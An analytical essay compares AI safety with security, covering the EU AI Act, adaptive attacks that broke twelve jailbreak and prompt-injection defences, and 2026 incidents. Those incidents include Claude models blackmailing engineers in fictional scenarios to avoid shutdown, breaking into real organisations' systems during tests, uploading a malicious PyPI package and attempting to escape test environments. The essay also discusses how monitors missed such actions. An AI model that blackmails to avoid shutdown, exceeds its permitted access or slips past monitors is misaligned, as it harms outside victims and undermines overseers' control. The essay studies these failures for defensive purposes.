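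Observers disagreed about how much had changed. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie published a statement that described the centre as continuing the institute's core mission. In *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics*, Carvao (2025) saw a shift from reducing long-term risk towards innovation, speed and competition. The testing supports the first reading, but the tasks on foreign competition and regulation support Carvao's because they are a change of purpose.

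Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act covers both safety and security. It requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applicants, to be robust and secure. Robustness means coping with errors, faults and inconsistencies, while cybersecurity means resisting outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities to change what a system does. Data poisoning is among the attacks the article lists. The article therefore separates safety from security by cause, but the same company is responsible for both. For the general-purpose models that pose the greatest risks, Article 55 adds a duty to protect the model and its physical infrastructure, which is directly relevant to the theft of model weights. That duty has applied since August 2025.

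The Article 15 duties do not apply yet, because an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that have their own safety laws. The Act still treats robustness and cybersecurity as separate requirements.

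### Separate fields or joint work

Lin and colleagues want separate terms partly because the two fields use different tools. In their example, Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line. She can add a checksum, a short number computed from the message, which Bob computes again on arrival to see whether noise has changed the message. The checksum won't reveal changes made by an opponent, who can compute a new one to match the altered message. To detect those changes, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key shared only with Bob.

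Machine learning has a similar division. Qi and colleagues describe ordinary safety training as reducing the average loss, and security as a contest against the worst that an adversary can do. In symbols, training for ordinary use looks for

min_θ E[L(θ, x)],

where θ stands for the model's weights, x for an input from ordinary use, and L for how bad the result is. E is the average over those inputs. Training against an attacker looks for

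min_θ E[max_δ L(θ, x + δ)],

where δ is any change that the attacker can make to the input. Safety researchers can count it as progress if failures become rarer, whereas security researchers often lose faith in a defence once a single attack gets past it.

Separate names also make it easier to see when nobody is doing one of the jobs. The FDA already had a risk-management framework for the safety of medical devices, but in 2014 it had to issue guidance to make sure vendors considered cybersecurity. Similarly, Qi and colleagues found that the technical report on Meta's Llama 2 model used the word "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, none of them in a discussion of AI security. A word count is crude evidence, since developers can test for attacks under another name, but it suggests that a team whose job is "safety" may not think of attackers as its responsibility.

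Qi and colleagues suggest that an American company could be liable for harm resulting from a model it released without guardrails. If the company had followed best practice and a user broke through the guardrails, a court might find that the user's act broke the causal link between the company and the harm. Diplomats also have reason to keep the terms distinct. The United States found it easier to share nuclear safety techniques than nuclear security techniques, because sharing security techniques could expose weaknesses in its own defences. Chinese and Russian each have a single word for both safety and security, so negotiators had to specify which they meant.

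Putting everything under "security" carries a different risk, that governments will think mainly of national security. When Britain renamed its institute, the research group AI Now, which studies the social effects of AI, took the new partnership with a defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to military and national security uses of AI. The British institute's remit no longer includes bias, which gives some support to the worry that its focus would narrow. But its letter to Burnham is evidence against the stronger claim that a security institute will neglect misalignment.

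The best argument for joint work is that safety and security failures are connected. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and Qi and colleagues accept that this reduces accidental harm. But a determined fraudster will not give up after one refusal, so a team that tests only plain requests will overestimate the safeguard. Lin and colleagues add that an attacker may be able to disable a safety device such as an emergency shutdown mechanism. They also warn that a fix for one harmful behaviour can open a new route for prompt injection.

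Defences can conflict too. In adversarial training, developers train a model on hostile inputs so that it learns to withstand them, but this can make it less accurate on ordinary ones. Suppose the hospital has to choose between two versions of its agent. Version A fails on 1% of ordinary inputs and on every hostile input. Version B, after adversarial training, fails on 5% of ordinary inputs and 40% of hostile ones. If all failures are equally harmful and a share *p* of inputs is hostile, the two versions do equally badly when

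0.01(1 − *p*) + *p* = 0.05(1 − *p*) + 0.4*p*,

which gives *p* = 0.0625, or one input in 16. Below that share A causes fewer failures, and above it B does.

A safety team that looked only at ordinary inputs would choose A, and a security team that looked only at attacks would choose B. The hospital needs both sets of failure rates and an estimate of how often it will be attacked. Attacks may become more frequent once attackers learn that it has chosen A. Lin and colleagues insist on separate definitions, but they also want mixed teams and a single process for managing the risks.

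## Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

### Anderson on machine learning

Anderson wrote about machine learning mainly as a component that attackers could fool. "New Directions?", chapter 25 of his 2020 textbook, describes four kinds of attack. Attackers can poison the data that a model learns from. They can alter an input so that the model gets it wrong, for instance by putting small stickers on a 30 mph sign so that a car reads it as 60. By sending enough queries, they can build a working imitation of a model, and they may also extract private records that it has memorised. They can also choose inputs that take as long as possible to process.

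Two of Anderson's observations extend his argument about connected cars to machine learning. He thought blind spots in neural networks were mathematically inevitable, because the inputs can vary in so many ways at once. He also noted that an attack developed on one model often works on another trained on similar data, so models from different companies can share a weakness, much as identical cars can. He and his colleagues tried giving each copy of a model its own secret key, which moved the blind spots to different places.

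Anderson advised protecting the whole system rather than relying on the model. A carmaker could make its vision system less sensitive, so that it is harder to fool, and add radar and ultrasonic sensors. Or it could make one component so fragile that an attack would set off an alarm, and the car would then slow down or stop.

Anderson and Shumailov developed the alarm in *Situational Awareness and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021). They had found it much easier to detect an attack than to build a model that could resist one. Their method trains a network to avoid certain internal values. If one of those values appears, the input is probably unlike anything in the training data and may be hostile. But someone who wants to stop the traffic could fill the streets with hostile images, which would set off the alarm and push every car into its cautious mode. They called this "stress jamming"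 and left it for future research.

In *Security Engineering and Machine Learning*, a lecture from the same year, Anderson asked whether engineers should design for the average case or the worst case. He answered "worst case" only for inputs that waste computing time, which can slow a language system by a factor of hundreds. He said designers should plan for those inputs or cap the computation. For inputs that cause wrong answers, he thought alarms often took fewer resources than robustness. He remarked that people can't all live in castles, and that stopping every adversary all the time takes a lot of resources for machines too.

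*Assurance and Sustainability* lists testing AI systems, before deployment and continuously afterwards, as one of its open research problems, not as a policy demand. Anderson's example involved no attacker: vision systems trained mostly on photographs of white people are worse at spotting people with darker skin, so self-driving cars might be more likely to kill black pedestrians.

None of these works deals with today's chatbots and agents. The comparisons with them below are not Anderson's.

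### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

For the imaginary cars with the brake bug, the failure rate in ordinary driving was a poor guide to what an attacker could do. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem in language models when they tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Developers had usually tested such defences against fixed lists of old attacks, or against generic automated attacks that used little computing power. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, using several kinds of automated search and an online contest with more than 500 participants. They broke all 12 defences, and their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the developers of most had originally reported success rates near zero.

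Two of the defences are Spotlighting, which marks the text that the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. As few as 1% of a standard set of fixed attacks succeeded against them, but an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. The 1% figure is correct only for attackers who never learn anything about the defence.

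The higher figures have limits too. Nasr and colleagues assumed attackers with plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be beaten, not what resources that would take. A defence that takes a day of computing to beat may still deter a casual fraudster. They also used different benchmarks for different defences, so the results don't show which defence is best.

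Even so, this part of Anderson's argument applies to AI almost unchanged. The difference is in how the developer can respond to an attack. A carmaker that learns which message disables the brakes can reject that message, but Nasr and colleagues found that adding defensive instructions to the prompt did not measurably change which types of attack worked, so there was no single bug to remove.

### Retraining as a patch

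AI is easier to patch than a car in one respect, because a company that runs a model on its own servers can replace it for every user at once, without a lab car or a visit to a garage. But the replacement's behavior is harder to predict, because retraining changes weights that the model may use for many unrelated tasks. Developers therefore can't retest just one part, as a carmaker can after changing one controller. If the UN rules on car updates covered retrained models, developers would nearly always have to say that a change might affect something regulators had approved.

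*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) shows how a patch can improve a model's test results without fixing the model. Earlier versions of Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. The researchers first tried the obvious remedy, training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in similar scenarios. Its rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasoning cut the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples cut it to about 1%.

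Training on cases like the test looked like a successful patch, but it did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues considered such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. Training on conversations in which users asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas worked better. It matched the best result on the original test with about a twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better in an audit. Retraining can therefore produce a broad improvement, but a developer can't confirm this by repeating the test that the model failed.

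It can also make behaviour worse elsewhere. Anthropic described an example in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). It trained two versions of its model Claude Mythos 5. Training for the first included exercises meant to teach limits, such as impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. Training for the second left these out and penalised unnecessary questions to the user. Employees found the second version much more usable, and safety tests showed only a small decline, within the usual variation between training runs. Anthropic released the second version, but later concluded that removing the exercises had been a mistake and had probably helped make Mythos 5 unusually misaligned.

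Patching is even less effective once a developer has published a model's weights. A carmaker can recall its cars, and Anderson expected that inspectors would one day keep cars with outdated software off the road. A developer can publish improved weights but can't make anyone delete the old ones, and a criminal who prefers the old version will keep it. So testing before release, which Anderson thought was becoming less important for cars, is important again for these models.

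Developers can still patch the software around a model, including its filters, its permissions and the barriers between it and other computers. This is close to Anderson's advice about vision systems. Such patching works only where the developer controls that software, which rules out most copies of published weights.

### Threats from the model itself

Neither of Anderson's assumptions about failure fits a misaligned model well, because its failures are not random and no outsider causes them. The nearest equivalent in ordinary security is an employee who misuses legitimate access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) partly treats the problem this way, listing as risks both the theft of model weights and the company's own models hacking their way out of its systems.

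In *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that AI safety should borrow from security. He distinguished ordinary paranoia, which means blocking each attack one can think of, from the security mindset, which means looking for a design that is safe on as few assumptions as possible. He thought the security mindset was needed even if the AI was not hostile, because a capable system that searches hard for ways to reach a goal will consider options its designers never imagined, and some of those will run through gaps in the safeguards.

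In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), the AI researcher Quintin Pope argued that machine learning is unlike computer security because security specialists face intelligent opponents who are looking for flaws, whereas training a model doesn't create such an opponent by default. He also pointed out that neural networks often keep working after someone removes or rearranges some of their layers, which would break most carefully engineered software.

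The second objection is weaker, because surviving random damage is different from surviving an attack. The kind of network that still works after losing a layer can also misread a road sign because of a few stickers. The first objection is stronger, because a developer has some influence over what a model tries to do and can reduce the threat at its source, whereas a bank can't change what burglars want. One reply is that safeguards exist for the cases in which this influence has failed, so designing them on the assumption that the model is well behaved defeats their purpose.

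Testing is also harder when a model can recognise a test. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and warned that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results of the alignment assessment. Volkswagen's cars behaved differently in emissions tests because engineers had programmed them to, but a model may learn to do so without anyone intending it.

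### The 2026 test incidents

In 2026 four Claude models broke into real organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests. Each test was a "capture the flag" exercise, in which a model must break into a practice machine and retrieve a secret. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that had built the tests.

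Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) described the first three incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September, Anthropic had concluded that it had relied too much on what the models said they believed, and that the models' conduct was also misaligned. Considering the human mistakes, the models' conduct and the breaches separately makes the incidents easier to understand.

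The open connection was an accident, and a security or operations team could have caught it by checking the network before each test. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* described the incidents as a problem in the evaluation supply chain, since one contractor had built all four tests. Anthropic had also written the prompts badly. It wrongly told the model there was no internet access and didn't specify which systems were off limits.

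The fourth incident involved a more traditional safety fault. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to quit the task, but the quit command didn't work. It tried to quit seven more times during the run, and also broke into an outside organisation's machine. A safety engineer would recognise this as an emergency stop that nobody had tested. When Anthropic replayed a different incident with a working way to quit, the model quit every time within four turns of finding its target gone.

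The models' conduct was a problem for the alignment team. Mythos 5 planned to upload a malicious software package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. It wrote in its reasoning that this would be a real attack if the internet were real, then concluded that everything was simulated. Anthropic later showed other copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence, one piece at a time, and they judged 79% of it to be from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly described the evidence as real in only 1% of its actions.

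Correcting the model's stated belief was not enough to change its behaviour. Researchers edited the record just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan. Stronger evidence that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which the model said so from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. An explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

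Claude Opus 4.7 made a different error. It recognised it was attacking a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It acted against the company in about 69% of replays, and in about 23% when researchers added a notice that access was not permitted. A direct instruction from the operator stopped it completely. The third model, an internal research model, stopped by itself after recognising a real company's name, but did so in only 5.5% of short replays from that point.

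This evidence bears on the dispute between Yudkowsky and Pope. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to hide what they had done, which fits Pope's view that training doesn't produce an enemy by default. But a model that kept looking for a way to finish its exercise gained access to other people's systems, which is the kind of danger Yudkowsky described.

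Training also made a large difference. In later simulations, Mythos 5 tried to leave its test environment in 59% of runs, compared with 15% for Claude Opus 5 and none for Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also deliberately trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks it could cheat at. That version attacked a simulated copy of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in 38% of runs, while none of the ordinary models did. Developers can therefore influence the threat, as Pope's argument implies, but they can also increase it by accident. In an April review, Anthropic had flagged problems in more than 10% of the training tasks then in use.

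For the organisations that the models broke into, these were ordinary security breaches, and their security teams had the same job whether the intruder was a criminal or a misaligned model. Most of the methods were basic, such as exploiting weak passwords. Anthropic could reach only two of the first three victims at the time, and neither had noticed the intrusion. But PyPI's own security systems removed the malicious package within an hour. By then 15 outside systems had installed it, and one of them had leaked credentials that gave Mythos 5 access to a security company's database.

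Anthropic also checked whether its existing safeguards would have caught the first three incidents. Cyber classifiers are filters that block hacking in its released models. Auto mode checks a coding agent's actions before the agent takes them, and the offline monitor reviews records afterwards.

| Model | Cyber classifiers | Auto mode | Offline monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Would have blocked it | Would have denied 66% of actions | Would probably have missed it |
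| Internal research model | Would have blocked it | Would have denied 7% of actions | Would have caught it, probably only because the model described the harm |
| Opus 4.7 | Would have blocked it | Would have denied 55% of actions | Would have caught it |

The classifiers did best, but Anthropic had switched them off because the tests required the models to hack. The offline monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. When researchers removed that reasoning from the record, the monitor flagged about 50%. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was trying to deceive the monitor. Even so, the designers of the next monitor will have to check a model's explanations against other evidence, as a security engineer would check a suspect's account.

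Anthropic now asks outside testers to have the model try to escape from the test environment before an evaluation starts, under close supervision and without an internet connection. This is ordinary security testing with the model as the attacker. Anthropic also asks the testers to confirm that each task is possible, because agents that can't complete a task often look for other routes, which makes them more likely to behave like attackers.
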